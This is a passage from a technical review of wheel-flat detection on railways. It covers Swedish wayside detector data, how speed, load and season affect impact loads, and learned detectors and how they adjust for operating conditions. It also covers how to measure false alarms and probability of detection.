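In every group of 28 or more passages, speed accounted for less than 7% of the variation. The higher values come from small groups in which a few flats appear repeatedly. For example, speed accounted for 71.5% of the variation among empty wagons with flats of 120 to 139 mm, but that group had only 14 passages.

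The length of a wheel flat also predicted the peak load poorly. In her thesis, Mattsson found no clear correlation between the two. Using the same data, Nielsen and colleagues found that load rose with length in most speed groups, as expected, but with very large scatter. Loaded wagons with flats of 70 to 79 mm gave peak loads from about 125 to 300 kN. Loads from the simulated 75 mm flat cover nearly the same range when the lateral position varies, which suggests that the position of the contact could account for much of the scatter. The depths of the flats, which nobody recorded, probably account for more.

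The lack of readings above 350 kN is weaker evidence than it looks, because the workshop records Mattsson had to use are likely to miss the worst cases. A wagon stopped on the way by a high-level alarm would probably not have returned to Luleå for repair. Higher readings do occur in Swedish traffic, where the detector at Sunderbyn recorded five peaks above 350 kN between October 2017 and April 2018, the highest at 455 kN.

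The selection also removed weak signals. Mattsson left out a wheelset if she found no jump in the dynamic load before the wheel was replaced, since the flat might have formed after the wheelset's last detector passage. That was sensible for studying impact loads, but the data cannot show how many flats a detector misses, because a learned detector would be tested only on flats that had already shown up in the readings.

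A wagon with a 75 mm flat on one wheel made two loaded and three empty journeys past the six detectors before the wheel was replaced. Readings differed widely between detectors on a single journey, and the same detectors tended to read high or low each time. This suggests that the sites themselves affect the readings, through their track, calibration or train speeds, because differences in the wheel's lateral position alone should have changed the order at random. The peak loads also showed no general decline over time, although the edges of the flat should have been wearing down.

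Another wheel, with a 75 mm flat that researchers scanned, had passed detectors elsewhere in Sweden eight times under load. Its peak loads were only 100 to 143 kN, and its dynamic loads 4 to 47 kN. Mattsson's simulated loads for comparable conditions were generally higher, and matched the measurements only at the most favourable lateral positions. The flat may have formed after some of these passages, most of the trains were lighter or slower than the simulated ones, and the detectors may understate short, sharp impacts. It is unclear from the data which explanation matters most.

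### Sixteen runs with one wheel

A controlled test showed the effect of speed much more clearly. In April 2018, Maglio and colleagues ran a passenger coach between two locomotives over the detector at Sunderbyn. The coach had one badly damaged wheel and an axle load of 14.5 tonnes. The train made three passes at 10 km/h, seven at 55 km/h and six at 100 km/h. The damaged wheel's peak load rose by about 0.95 kN for each extra km/h, or about 85 kN between 10 and 100 km/h. The wheel at the other end of the axle had only minor marks, and its peak load rose by about 0.15 kN per km/h.

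The wheel had clusters of fatigue pits up to 1.8 mm deep and a hollow about 340 mm long, but no wheel flat. When the researchers removed the pits from the simulated surface, the peak loads fell by only about 10 kN, so the long, shallow hollow caused most of the impact. The pits would stand out in a photograph of the tread, but they added little to the force because they were small compared with the area where wheel and rail touch, and the wheel largely bridged them.

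The clear trend with speed at Sunderbyn is compatible with the scatter on the steel route. At Sunderbyn, one wheel crossed one detector at a fixed axle load and at speeds that varied tenfold. On the steel route, the loaded wagons in the analysis ran at 64 to 90 km/h. At 0.95 kN per km/h, that range would change the peak load by about 25 kN, whereas peak loads from loaded flats of 70 to 79 mm varied by about 175 kN. Differences in depth, contact position and detector could therefore hide the effect of speed there.

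Flats may also respond differently to speed than the hollow wheel does. If their peak load rises, dips and rises again as speed increases, a straight line will fit badly however accurate the measurements are. For the 75 mm flat under an empty wagon, Mattsson's simulations gave nearly the same maximum load at all speeds above 70 km/h in the worst lateral position. Most of the Swedish passages were by empty wagons at 69 to 120 km/h, so this simulation would predict a weak correlation between speed and load.

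In the controlled test, the researchers wanted the damage to hit the same point in the detector on every run, but they managed this only at 10 km/h, because for faster runs the train had to start kilometres away. Their simulated loads matched the measured ones well near 100 km/h and were somewhat low near 55 km/h. They calibrated the model on the same tests, so the match is weaker evidence of how it would perform on another wheel. In the simulations, load rose more slowly with speed between 100 and 200 km/h and faster again above 200, so a speed correction fitted to the measured range could fail on faster trains.

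### Brake blocks and seasons

Healthy wheels also give different signals, partly because cast-iron brake blocks roughen the tread. This roughness peaks at wavelengths around 6 cm. Empty steel wagons at Degerbäcken average 98.5 km/h, so the roughness excites the track at about 450 Hz. Loaded wagons average 81.7 km/h, which lowers the frequency to about 380 Hz. Both frequencies are near 350 Hz, where acceptance tests in 2006 found this type of detector inaccurate.

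The difference in dynamic load is consistent between sites. At Skorped, loaded wagons averaged 16.4 kN with cast-iron brake blocks and 10.7 kN with composite ones, close to the averages at Degerbäcken. The blocks may not explain the whole difference, because the wagons with composite blocks run mainly on a southern circuit with gentler slopes, where they brake less and so wear their treads less.

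Fixed limits are largely insensitive to this difference. Nielsen and colleagues counted alarms over about two million axle passages between January 2020 and July 2024. Ratio alarms came from 0.114% of the axles with cast-iron blocks and 0.126% of those with composite blocks, although the average dynamic load was about 50% higher for the cast-iron group. For an anomaly detector, however, replacing the cast-iron blocks would shift the whole range of healthy signals, so a threshold set on the old fleet would no longer give the same false alarm rate.

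Winter should raise impact loads for several reasons. Brake blocks can freeze to the wheels of a waiting train, and ice lowers friction, so more wheels slide and develop flats. Frozen ground stiffens the track, which raised the peak load in the simulations at 100 km/h and above. Snow and ice also add a little weight to the wagons, and the average axle load of the empty steel wagons rises slightly each winter at both Degerbäcken and Skorped.

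At Degerbäcken the dynamic loads were higher in winter, but at Skorped the empty wagons with cast-iron blocks gave higher readings in summer, as did both empty and loaded wagons on the main track at Mellansjö. The same fleet passes all three sites, so neither frozen ground nor a winter increase in flats can explain the opposite seasonal patterns unless the sites differ in some other way. The Mellansjö readings are also doubtful because the average dynamic load of the empty wagons exceeded their mean load. That would mean ordinary wheels were repeatedly leaving the rail, and Nielsen and colleagues point out that the impacts ought to be audible beside the track. The cause of the difference between the sites has not been found, and a seasonal correction fitted at Degerbäcken would shift the readings for empty wagons at Skorped in the wrong direction.

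## How do learned wheel-fault detectors allow for speed, load and train type?

A correction fitted at one site can fail at the next, so researchers who train detectors try to account for operating conditions within the method itself, in four main ways. They can remove the effect of speed and load from the features before scoring them, or give the model measured speed and load as extra inputs. They can also train the model on a wide range of traffic and let it learn what matters, or train it to rely on features that stay the same across domains, which are sets of data each recorded under similar conditions. Many studies combine these methods. Most of the error rates below come from simulated trains.

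### Removing speed and load from the signal

A wheel flat strikes the rail once per turn at any speed. Order analysis uses this to remove part of the effect of speed. It plots vibration against the wheel's angle instead of time, which puts the strikes in the same place for every train. Shim, Koo and Park (2023), in *A Methodology of Condition Monitoring System Utilizing Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning*, apply order analysis to simulated on-board vibration from a metro train. They then convert the signal from one wheel turn into a small image of its frequencies, which a neural network classifies.

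A detector beside the track can instead look for the strike rate, which is how often a flat hits the rail. *Wheel Out-of-Roundness Detection Using an Envelope Spectrum Analysis* (Gonçalves, Mosleh and colleagues, 2023) first finds the frequency band in which the signal is most impulsive, around 1,240 Hz in its example. It then tracks the strength of the vibration in that band, which pulses once per wheel revolution if there is a flat. For a simulated 20 mm flat on a passenger train, the expected pulse rate was 10.28 Hz at 100 km/h and 14.4 Hz at 140 km/h, and the analysis gave 10.50 and 14.20 Hz. These errors are smaller than the change in strike rate as workshops machine a worn wheel to a smaller diameter.

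The strike rate determines only the timing of the impacts. Peak height still rose with speed, and the method treats a high peak as a sign of damage. The healthy wheel used for comparison also ran on smoother track than the damaged wheels, so the study does not show how high a healthy wheel's peaks would be on rough track at 140 km/h.

Mohammadi and colleagues remove the effects of speed, load and track unevenness together, without measuring any of them. On a simulated freight train of five two-axle wagons, the study compares four ways of reducing an accelerometer record to features:

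- The autoregressive model gives 40 features, the coefficients a₁ to a₄₀ in x(t) = a₁x(t−1) + … + a₄₀x(t−40) + e(t), where e(t) is the prediction error. Doubling the whole signal doubles the error but leaves every coefficient unchanged, so these features ignore the overall strength of the vibration. They still respond to its frequencies, which also shift with speed.
- An autoregressive model with an additional input signal gives 80 features.
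- A wavelet transform gives 468.
- Principal component analysis, applied directly to the signal, gives four.

The later steps are the same for all four sets. The method discards the largest principal components, which are attributed to speed, load and other conditions, until the discarded components together account for more than 80% of the variance. It then combines the remaining components into one Mahalanobis score for the outlier test.

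The second and third feature sets gave no errors with any of the sensors, although the study concludes that only the second is robust when the sensor is on a sleeper. The plain autoregressive features also gave no errors with sensors on the rail, but some healthy scores there were very close to the threshold, and the sensor on the sleeper gave false alarms. The four principal components did worst, with false alarms and missed faults from single sensors, and two false alarms remained after the researchers combined sensors on both sides of the track. These counts probably understate the method's errors, because the researchers set the threshold from the mean and spread of the same healthy passages they used in the test.

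The discarding step can also remove part of the fault's effect. Suppose that speed makes healthy records vary along one direction in feature space with a standard deviation of 10 units, and that they vary by only 1 unit across this direction. If a flat moves a record by 5 units at right angles to the speed direction, all 5 units remain after normalisation. At 30° to the speed direction, only 5 × sin 30° = 2.5 units remain. If the flat changes the features exactly as a faster train would, nothing remains. Some overlap is likely, since a flat and a higher speed both make the rail vibrate more strongly.

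The partial loss matters less than it seems because the remaining 2.5 units stand out against a healthy spread of 1, whereas a shift along the speed direction would be hidden by a spread of 10. The Mahalanobis distance also scales deviations by the healthy spread, and without discarding anything it would give √((4.33/10)² + (2.5/1)²), or about 2.54, in this example. It also adds up small deviations over many features, which probably explains why merging restored the sensitivity that the wavelet features had lost.

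What the method discards depends on the healthy data, because principal component analysis ranks combinations by how much they vary, regardless of what causes the variation. If the training data contain few empty wagons, the effect of an empty wagon may fall among the small components that the method keeps and cause false alarms. If some of the "healthy" wheels have unnoticed flats, the method may discard part of the effect of flats. The method is also linear, while the force from a flat can rise, dip and rise again with speed. Mohammadi and colleagues mention non-linear versions but did not test them.

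Tracking wear over time raises the same problem. Mao, Wang and colleagues write in *SWDAE* that load, track conditions and temperature disturb the vibration of metro wheels enough to mask the wear trend. They train an unsupervised network to extract a wear indicator despite these disturbances.

### Giving speed and load to the model

A model that receives speed and load as inputs can adjust for them, for example by accepting a vibration at 120 km/h that it would flag at 40 km/h. Lourenço and colleagues measured how much this helps, using a simulated detector with one accelerometer and one strain gauge. An algorithm found the peaks that passing wheels make in the strain signal, which gave their number, timing and the strain at each. The classifier used these measurements and, in some versions, the compressed accelerometer signal. It consisted of many small decision trees, each correcting the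 errors of those before it. The researchers ran every version with and without speed and load, using four peak-finding algorithms.

| Inputs to the classifier | Accuracy without speed and load | Accuracy with speed and load |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration and number of wheels | 70–76% | 80–83% |
| Vibration and timing of wheels | 54–62% | 69–72% |
| Timing of wheels only | 76–84% | 85–89% |
| Strain under each wheel only | 90–93% | 93–94% |
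| Vibration and strain under each wheel | 86–89% | 89–91% |

Including speed and load as inputs added 5 to 15 percentage points when the model had no direct measure of strain, and 1 to 4 points when it had one. This would make sense if strain already reflects the load, since a heavier wheel bends the rail more. For passages with flats, the strain-based versions did not clearly benefit from the extra inputs.

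Part of the gain may come from the design of the simulations. Healthy trains ran under six loading schemes, from empty to full and unevenly loaded, but every faulty train was fully loaded. A classifier given the load can therefore learn that any train not fully loaded is healthy. If the six schemes were equally common, load alone would correctly identify five out of six healthy passages. On a real line, this rule would make the model miss flats under empty wagons, which is where most Swedish warnings come from. Speed is a weaker clue of the same kind. *Boosting-inspired online learning with transfer for railway maintenance* (2025), which uses a very similar simulated data set, lists faulty-train speeds of 60, 80, 100, 120 and 200 km/h, while healthy trains ran over a wider range.

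The extra information can also be wrong when it matters most, because flats and polygonised wheels distort the strain signal. The peak-finding algorithms became much less accurate when both kinds of damage occurred in the same passage. An error in the wheel count can make a freight train look like a different type of train. A separate axle counter would reduce this risk but would require more equipment beside the track.

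The simplest way to account for speed is to fit a curve. *Research on Wheel Flat Recognition Based on Wayside Wheel–Rail Force* simulates how impact force depends on flat length and speed for heavy-haul wagons with 840 mm wheels, fits a polynomial to the results, and uses it to estimate flat length from measured force and speed. Fourteen force channels on the rail cover the whole circumference of the wheel, and a field test supported the method. However, the estimate requires each force at a given speed to correspond to one flat length. In the Swedish passages, flats of similar length gave widely scattered forces, and a single curve does not account for the depth of the flat or the part of it that touched the rail.

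### Training on a wide range of traffic

Data from ordinary traffic already include a mix of speeds, loads and vehicles. Krummenacher and colleagues trained on such data, using wheel forces measured by a permanently installed system on the Swiss network. Their learned methods outperformed classical ones for wheel flats and were the first to predict shelling and non-round wheels.

Their neural networks further improved the results for flats and non-round wheels through two design choices. The first is multiple instance learning, which trains on all the sensors' records of a wheel as a group, with one label for the whole wheel. It is used because each sensor measures a different part of the wheel, so only one may record the flat. The second is shift-invariant layers, which respond to an impact in the same way wherever it falls in the record. Both choices account for where the flat lands, which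 has a large effect on the force. The network learns the effects of speed and load from examples.

Learned or rule-based algorithms of this general kind have reached daily use in Switzerland, according to SCS, the engineering company contracted to implement them. Its *Detection of wheel faults with smart algorithms* reports that SCS tested and implemented several for Swiss Federal Railways, using signals from the checkpoints that weigh passing trains. The algorithms recognise wheel faults and estimate the severity of some, which allows the railway to report the vehicle to its operator.

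Most other researchers have no such archive and simulate a chosen set of conditions, sometimes a very narrow one. Kim, Jayaprakasam and colleagues (2020), in *Defect Prediction of Railway Wheel Flats*, trained a network on axle-box signals from a vehicle running at a constant 60 km/h on straight, perfectly even track, in order to study the effect of flats without other disturbances. Their 500 signal segments came from five flat depths, four sensor positions and 25 successive wheel turns. Shim and colleagues simulated 4,977 cases that differed in wheel diameter and in the number, size and position of flats, but all at 20 km/h.

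Later studies cover far more conditions, but seldom evenly. *Support Vector Machine and k-Means Clustering for Advanced Wheel Flat Identification* (2026), from a group that includes Araliya Mosleh, simulates a six-car Portuguese passenger train. It compares a supervised classifier with k-means clustering, an unsupervised method that groups similar passages. The flats were all on one wheel and were short, at 10 to 25 mm for mild damage and 28 to 50 mm for severe damage. At 120 km/h, the signal from an 11 mm flat closely resembled that from a healthy wheel.

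| Study | Healthy trains | Faulty trains | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Freight, 40–120 km/h, six load schemes | 80 km/h, full load | No errors in 143 passages |
| Shim and colleagues | Metro, 20 km/h | 20 km/h | About 97% accuracy |
| Lourenço and colleagues | Freight and passenger, 40–220 km/h, six load schemes | 60–200 km/h, full load | 94% accuracy |
| *Support Vector Machine and k-Means Clustering for Advanced Wheel Flat Identification* | Passenger, 40–220 km/h, three loads | 120 or 200 km/h | 100% accuracy at 120 km/h, 99.3% at 200 km/h |

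The last row gives accuracies for sorting passages into healthy, mildly damaged and severely damaged, using eight accelerometers. With a single accelerometer, the supervised classifier was most accurate when the sensor was on the rail opposite the damaged wheel, at 100% for 120 km/h and 96% for 200 km/h. With the sensor on the damaged side, its accuracy was 97.3% and 92%. Each test had 150 passages, 50 of each kind, so 92% means 12 errors.

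The classifier did almost as well without the normalisation step on which Mohammadi and colleagues rely. Over the four single-sensor tests, it made 22 errors with normalisation and merging, and 27 when it worked directly on the 40 autoregressive features. The researchers take this as a reason to drop the extra steps and save computing time, but the result may hold only for this test. They trained and scored a separate classifier for each speed, using only damaged passages at that speed. The 50 healthy passages were spread over speeds from 40 to 220 km/h, so differences in speed could have helped the classifier tell most of them from the damaged ones. A single classifier for all speeds, with healthy and damaged wheels at each, would have a harder task and might benefit more from normalisation.

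Clustering was much less robust to changes in speed. At 120 km/h it sorted the passages without error using a sensor opposite the damaged wheel. At 200 km/h its accuracy with all eight sensors was 75.2%, because the scores of healthy, mildly damaged and severely damaged wheels overlapped. The study attributes this to stronger vibration and shifts in the main frequencies. Detecting a flat without grading its severity produced no errors at either speed.

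Unlike a simulation, a test rig uses a real wheel. It can cover a wide range of speeds but cannot reproduce the differences in track, weather and rolling stock found in service. *Data-driven diagnosis of railway wheel flat* describes tests on a full-scale rig at up to 300 km/h, with up to 12,000 km of running. The method reached 98% accuracy from acceleration alone, without a speed sensor, and the vertical signal was not always the most useful.

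### Learning features that hold across domains

Domain adaptation trains a network on labelled data from one domain, the source, and data with few or no labels from another, the target. The source might be a controlled test and the target an ordinary line. Training aims to make the network classify the source data correctly and produce features that have the same distribution in both domains. A classifier fitted to the source features should then also work on the target.

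One common measure of the mismatch is the maximum mean discrepancy, the distance between the average features of the two domains:

MMD² = ‖ (1/n) Σ φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ φ(yⱼ) ‖²

Here the xᵢ are the n source records, the yⱼ are the m target records, and φ turns a record into features. Training minimises the classification error plus a multiple of this distance. *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis* (2025) cites a method of this type that accurately diagnosed gearbox faults at variable speed.

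An adversarial method replaces the formula with a second network, which is trained to identify a record's domain from its features. The first network is trained to produce features that make this impossible. Chen, Zhou and Ni (2022), in *Wheel condition assessment of high-speed trains under various operational conditions*, applied this method to vibration measured on board trains on the Lanxin high-speed line in north-western China, where altitude and environment vary greatly. The source domain was a well-controlled test on one section of the line, and the target was another section. They matched the domains both as a whole and class by class, so that worn wheels in one section were matched with worn wheels in the other.

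Class-by-class matching needs some labels from the target, and Chen and colleagues found an easy way to get them. A new or newly reprofiled wheel can safely count as intact, so the railway gets labelled healthy data after every reprofiling. The method outperformed three baseline models on data from before and after reprofiling. This is field evidence for a change of site, which most wheel studies lack. However, the before and after records also come from different dates, so a change in weather or traffic could have made the two groups easier to separate.

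Labels from the target domain matter because matching only the overall distributions can cause many false alarms. In each classifier test of the Porto group's 2026 study, two thirds of the passages had a damaged wheel, while on the Swedish steel route roughly one axle in 800 triggered a ratio alarm. If a network trained on the Porto mixture had to make the Swedish data look the same, it would push a large share of healthy wheels towards the damaged group. Adaptation therefore works best when faults are about as common in both domains, or when labelled healthy wheels hold the healthy group in place, as in the Lanxin study.

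Adaptation also needs data from the new conditions first. *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis* points out that a machine in service can meet conditions that nobody has recorded. A railway faces this problem when a new type of wagon first passes its detector. Domain generalisation is meant for this case. It trains on several source domains at once and favours features that are consistent across them, on the assumption that they will also hold in an unseen domain. That assumption is reasonable if the new wagon's speed and weight lie between those of known types, but much less so if its brake blocks or wheel size are outside the range of the training data.

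The direct test of these strategies is to leave one speed, load, vehicle or site out of training, then measure how much accuracy falls and how much of it adaptation recovers. The Lanxin study comes closest, but its evidence is a ranking against three other models. Mohammadi and colleagues used only freight wagons, and the 2026 study used only a passenger train, so neither result shows whether a detector transfers between the two. The fall from error-free clustering at 120 km/h to 75.2% at 200 km/h does not measure this loss either, because the researchers refitted the clusters at the higher speed. A method that had to reuse its 120 km/h clusters would probably have done worse. Lourenço and colleagues simulate seasons of faster, slower, heavier and lighter trains, but their model updates itself as each season arrives, so they are testing continual learning.

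### From the simulator to the track

Researchers simulate wheel faults mainly because measurements from faulty wheels are hard to obtain. Shim and colleagues say South Korea's only test track costs about $7,500 a day, and passenger lines are free for only three or four hours before dawn. Gonçalves and colleagues say measurements from Portuguese monitoring systems are confidential, so they generated artificial ones based on conditions on the country's Northern Line.

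The Porto studies calculate the depth of each simulated flat directly from its length, although real flats of equal length vary in depth. Severity is therefore easier to classify in these data than on real wheels.

The added noise can also make the task easier. The 2026 study adds noise equal to 5% of the highest value in each record. At 120 km/h, the peak acceleration was about 10 m/s² with an 11 mm flat and about 228 m/s² with a 49 mm flat, so the noise before filtering would be about 0.5 m/s² and 11 m/s² respectively. Background noise on a real track is roughly the same whatever the state of the wheel, but in the simulation it grows with the damage, so a model could learn to use the noise level as a sign of damage. Shim and colleagues more realistically added vibration recorded on a real train of the same make on the same route, choosing the noisiest stretch.

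Another option is to mix data sources, as in *Data-driven intelligent detection model of railway vehicle wheels flat*, which combines simulated records with measurements from a single wheel on a rolling test bench to make the trained model more general. Domain adaptation can also adapt a model from simulated data (the source) to railway data (the target). *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* (2025) reviews a network that does this for track damage. The network learns frequency features that simulated and measured accelerations share, which improved the diagnosis of real track. The same approach should work for wheels, but the frequencies that a flat excites depend on train speed, so the shared features would also have to hold across speeds.

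A network can also estimate the properties of a flat instead of assigning a class. *Train wheel damage detection based on deep learning* (Cao) treats the task as finding the flat size that would make a model of the train and track reproduce the measured signal. In a field test in Singapore, the estimated size agreed with on-site measurements. Staff can check an estimate in millimetres against the wheel, and errors consistently in one direction at a particular speed or load would reveal a fault in the correction for speed or load.

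Accuracy on recorded signals can be much lower than in simulations. Shaju and colleagues classified defect types from ultrasound with a balanced accuracy of 0.66, meaning that the model correctly identified 66% of each type on average. The sensor and task differ from those in the Porto studies, so the comparison is only rough. According to the 2026 study, its own results will probably get worse on real measurements because the simulation leaves out weather, uncertain loads and noise. Mohammadi and colleagues named a field trial as their next step in 2023, but as of March 2026 the planned trial of the newer method with passenger and freight trains had not yet taken place.

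## How should false alarms and missed faults be measured when conditions vary?

Most results in the previous section are accuracies, meaning the share of all decisions that are correct. In one of those simulated tests, two thirds of the passages had a damaged wheel. Damaged wheels are far rarer in ordinary traffic, so most of a detector's alarms there can be false even if its accuracy is 99.9%.

### One million passages

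Suppose one million wheels pass a detector and 100 of them are faulty. The detector flags 95% of the faulty wheels and 0.1% of the healthy ones. It raises 95 true alarms, misses five faults and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so under 9% of its alarms are real. The usual measures describe this one detector very differently:

| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct decisions as a share of all decisions | 99.9% |
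| Balanced accuracy | Average of the shares of faulty and healthy wheels judged correctly | 97.5% |
| Recall | Share of faulty wheels flagged (1 minus the missed-fault rate) | 95% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are real | 8.7% |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.16 |

Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models for bearing fault diagnosis*, write accuracy as 1 − (1 − p)F − pM, where p is the share of faulty units, F the false alarm rate and M the missed-fault rate. With p at 1 in 10,000, a detector that never raised an alarm would miss every fault and still score 99.99%, higher than the detector in the example.

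Precision also depends on p, the share of wheels that are faulty. It equals pR / (pR + (1 − p)F), where R is recall and F is the false alarm rate. If two thirds of the wheels were faulty, the same detector would have a precision of over 99.9%. If a hard winter doubled the number of faulty wheels from 100 to 200, precision would rise from 9% to 16% although the detector was no better. Recall and the false alarm rate are therefore more useful to report than precision, because a railway can use them to work out the precision for its own traffic. With 100 faulty wheels, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one healthy wheel in 10,500 for half the alarms to be real.

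Two detectors with different mixes of errors can also be compared by cost. Bouketta and colleagues propose adding up the cost of all errors and dividing by the number of decisions. They suggest €100,000 or more for a missed brake fault and a few hundred euros for a needless inspection. At €100,000 per missed fault and €300 per false alarm, the five missed faults in the example would cost €500,000 and the 1,000 false alarms €300,000. If every false alarm meant calling out a recovery crew at about €3,000, the false alarms would cost €3 million, and a higher threshold would probably be cheaper.

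### Comparing detectors at every threshold

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty wheel scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Vieira and colleagues recommend this measure because it does not depend on how common faults are.

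However, the area under the ROC curve covers all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%, and a railway can tolerate only the very lowest. Rates up to 0.1% take up a thousandth of the horizontal axis, so a detector that found no faults in that range could still have an area of 0.999. On one data set in the bearing study, the areas for three of four fault types were above 0.967, but finding 90% of the faults of each type meant wrongly flagging between 6.5% and 9.1% of the signals without that fault. At a 6.5% false alarm rate, one million wheel passages, 100 of them with faults, would produce about 65,000 false alarms and 90 real ones.

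Bouketta and colleagues prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which drops sharply when false alarms outnumber real ones. But precision depends on how common faults are, so this area is informative only if faults are as common in the test data as in the traffic. The most useful single figure for a railway is probably the recall at a false alarm rate it can tolerate.

Few railway studies report anything close to this. Bouketta and colleagues reviewed 68 deep-learning studies of railway anomalies, published from 2019 onwards and covering doors, brakes and track as well as wheels. Of these, 42 reported accuracy, 36 the F1 score and 18 the ROC area. Only five reported the precision-recall area, and two weighted errors by cost. Most of the studies that trained models on normal data used proprietary data or data from a single operator, and fewer than a third of the 32 data sets in the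 survey are fully public. Bouketta and colleagues ask researchers to report missed-fault rates and to test across routes and fleets.

### The unit of counting

At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per wheel, a healthy freight train with 240 wheels has a 21% chance of at least one false alarm if errors are independent. A detector that measures 20 such trains a day would raise about five false alarms a day. Errors can also cluster. If a wrong speed reading made the model flag every wheel of one train in 1,000, the rate per wheel would still be 0.1%, but only 0.1% of trains would be affected instead of 21%.

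Error rates should therefore be reported in the unit that suits the decision. A railway that stops trains needs the rate per train, a workshop needs the rate per wheel over a month or a year, and a control room needs the number of alarms per day. None of these can be calculated from the rate per passage without knowing how the errors cluster.

The chance that several detectors all miss a fault also depends on whether their misses are independent. Suppose a wheel with a flat passes six detectors, each with a 60% chance of finding it. If the chances are independent, all six miss the flat only 0.4% of the time. If they miss it for a shared reason, such as the flat being shallow, that figure could approach 40%.

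Repeated passages of one wheel are not separate tests. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring*, discuss this problem for sensors fixed to aircraft, which measure the same crack many times as it grows. They expect most of the variation in the signal to come from differences between cracks of the same length, and more readings of one crack give no information about those differences. Their model gives each crack its own line relating signal to length, which separates variation between cracks from variation between readings.

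The 823 Swedish passages came from only 149 wheelsets, an average of 5.5 each. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent tests is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of passages, m the average number per wheelset and ρ the correlation between passages of the same wheelset. The 823 passages are equivalent to about 250 independent tests if the correlation is 0.5, and to 149 if it is 1.

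### What counts as a fault

Error counts also depend on how researchers define a fault. None of the Swedish passages reached the 350 kN stop limit, although many involved flats over 60 mm. The stop limit therefore missed every fault if a fault is defined as a flat over 60 mm, but made no errors if it is defined as a peak load over 350 kN, because no passage had a fault by that definition.

In 180 of the passages, the recorded flat length was 60 to 69 mm. For many of these wheels, the workshop's rounding or a measurement error of a few millimetres determines whether they count as faulty.

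It makes sense to define a fault by load when the aim is to protect the track, and by length or depth when the aim is to plan repairs. But a load definition is circular if the load is measured by the same detector that supplies the model's input. The model can then score perfectly while reproducing the sensor's errors, which could be large. Nielsen and colleagues report that Sweden's strain-gauge detectors are calibrated for dynamic loads by dropping a 25 kg weight on the rail, which does not reproduce the load of a passing train. No such procedure has been published for the fibre-optic detectors.

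A workshop measurement is independent of the detector, but it comes days or weeks after the passage, so someone has to work out when the damage began. A test on Mattsson's data would understate the missed-fault rate, because she kept only flats that had caused a jump in the detector's own readings.

### Detection against defect size

A single missed-fault rate mixes small flats, which are hard to find, with large ones. The probability of detection (POD) separates them. It is the probability that one inspection finds a defect that is present, usually drawn as a curve against the size of the defect. The simplest model assumes that the average signal rises in a straight line with size a, with a normally distributed spread σ around the line:

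POD(a) = Φ((β₀ + β₁a − t) / σ)

Here β₀ and β₁ are the intercept and slope of the line, t is the alarm threshold, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose a detector's average score is 20 + 1.5a for a flat of a millimetres, the threshold is 100 and the spread is 40. A 60 mm flat then has an average score of 110, and the detector finds it 60% of the time. Detection reaches 90% at about 87 mm. If researchers test the same detector at a single speed and load, which halves the spread to 20, detection appears to reach 90% at 70 mm, although in ordinary traffic it still reaches 90% only at about 87 mm. Xia and colleagues warn of this effect and write that a study must cover the full range of conditions in service, such as every temperature at which the sensor will operate. They add that POD curves are comparable only at the same false alarm rate, since a lower threshold raises both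 the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

Engineers often summarise the probability-of-detection curve by a₉₀, the crack size at which the probability of detection reaches 90%, and a₉₀/₉₅, the upper 95% confidence bound on that size. In an inspection of 40 cracks in bolt holes, a₉₀/₉₅ was about a quarter larger than the estimated a₉₀. Inspecting four times as many cracks would roughly halve the uncertainty in the curve but would not reduce the variation between cracks.

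Xia and colleagues also describe a simple method for repeated measurements that uses only the size of each defect when the sensor first detects it. Each defect contributes one number, which avoids the problem of repeated readings. In one test, sensors on 13 specimens first detected the cracks at lengths between 4.35 and 6.50 mm. If these lengths follow a normal distribution, a₉₀ is about 6.3 mm and a₉₀/₉₅ about 6.9 mm.

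The method should suit polygonisation and shelling, which grow gradually. It suits flats less well, because a single slide can create a flat at nearly its full length, in which case the length at first detection depends more on the slide than on the detector.

### How many wheels a test needs

If the true false alarm rate were 0.1%, the chance of no false alarms in 3,000 independent healthy passages would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A test with no false alarms in 3,000 such passages therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. In the first example, half the alarms would be real if the rate were one in 10,500. Showing that the rate is below that level takes about 31,500 independent passages without a false alarm. Sending one 240-wheel train past the detector 13 times gives more than 3,000 passages, but they are not independent.

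The same reasoning applies to faulty wheels. If a detector found only 90% of them, it would find 29 out of 29 with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. Finding all 29 therefore supports a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. NASA requires 29 flawed specimens for this kind of test in aerospace inspection. If the detector misses one wheel, it must find 45 out of 46 to support the same rate.

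A detector that finds 95% of faulty wheels has only a 23% chance of finding all 29 in the test, so failing the test does not show that its detection rate is below 90%.

A result for one combination of speed, load and train type does not carry over to others. Three speeds, two loads and two train types make 12 combinations, so testing 29 faulty wheels in each takes 348 tests. A detector that finds 99% of faulty wheels would have only a 3% chance of detecting the fault in all 348, so a realistic plan would allow some misses and use more wheels.

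Researchers could run the same 29 wheels at every speed and load, since each combination would still be tested on 29 different wheels. But if the faults on those wheels were easy to detect, the results would be too optimistic for every combination. For comparison, Mattsson's search of workshop records found 149 damaged wheelsets, counting all flat lengths.

Fitting a POD curve uses the data more efficiently, because it accounts for each signal's strength as well as whether it crossed the threshold. According to a damage-tolerance handbook on the website of AFGROW, a crack-growth program, many engineers and the US Air Force prefer the curve because it is more useful. The US military's inspection handbook recommends using at least 40 defects. Adding speed and load to the model would allow data from one condition to improve estimates for similar conditions, but the force from a wheel flat does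 not always rise steadily with speed, so a curve fitted at 40 and 100 km/h may be wrong at 70 km/h.

### Keeping training and test data apart

A model can also score well on a test by identifying individual wheels instead of damage. This can happen when passages of the same damaged wheel appear in both the training and test data, because every wheel has its own roughness and diameter and usually stays under the same vehicle.

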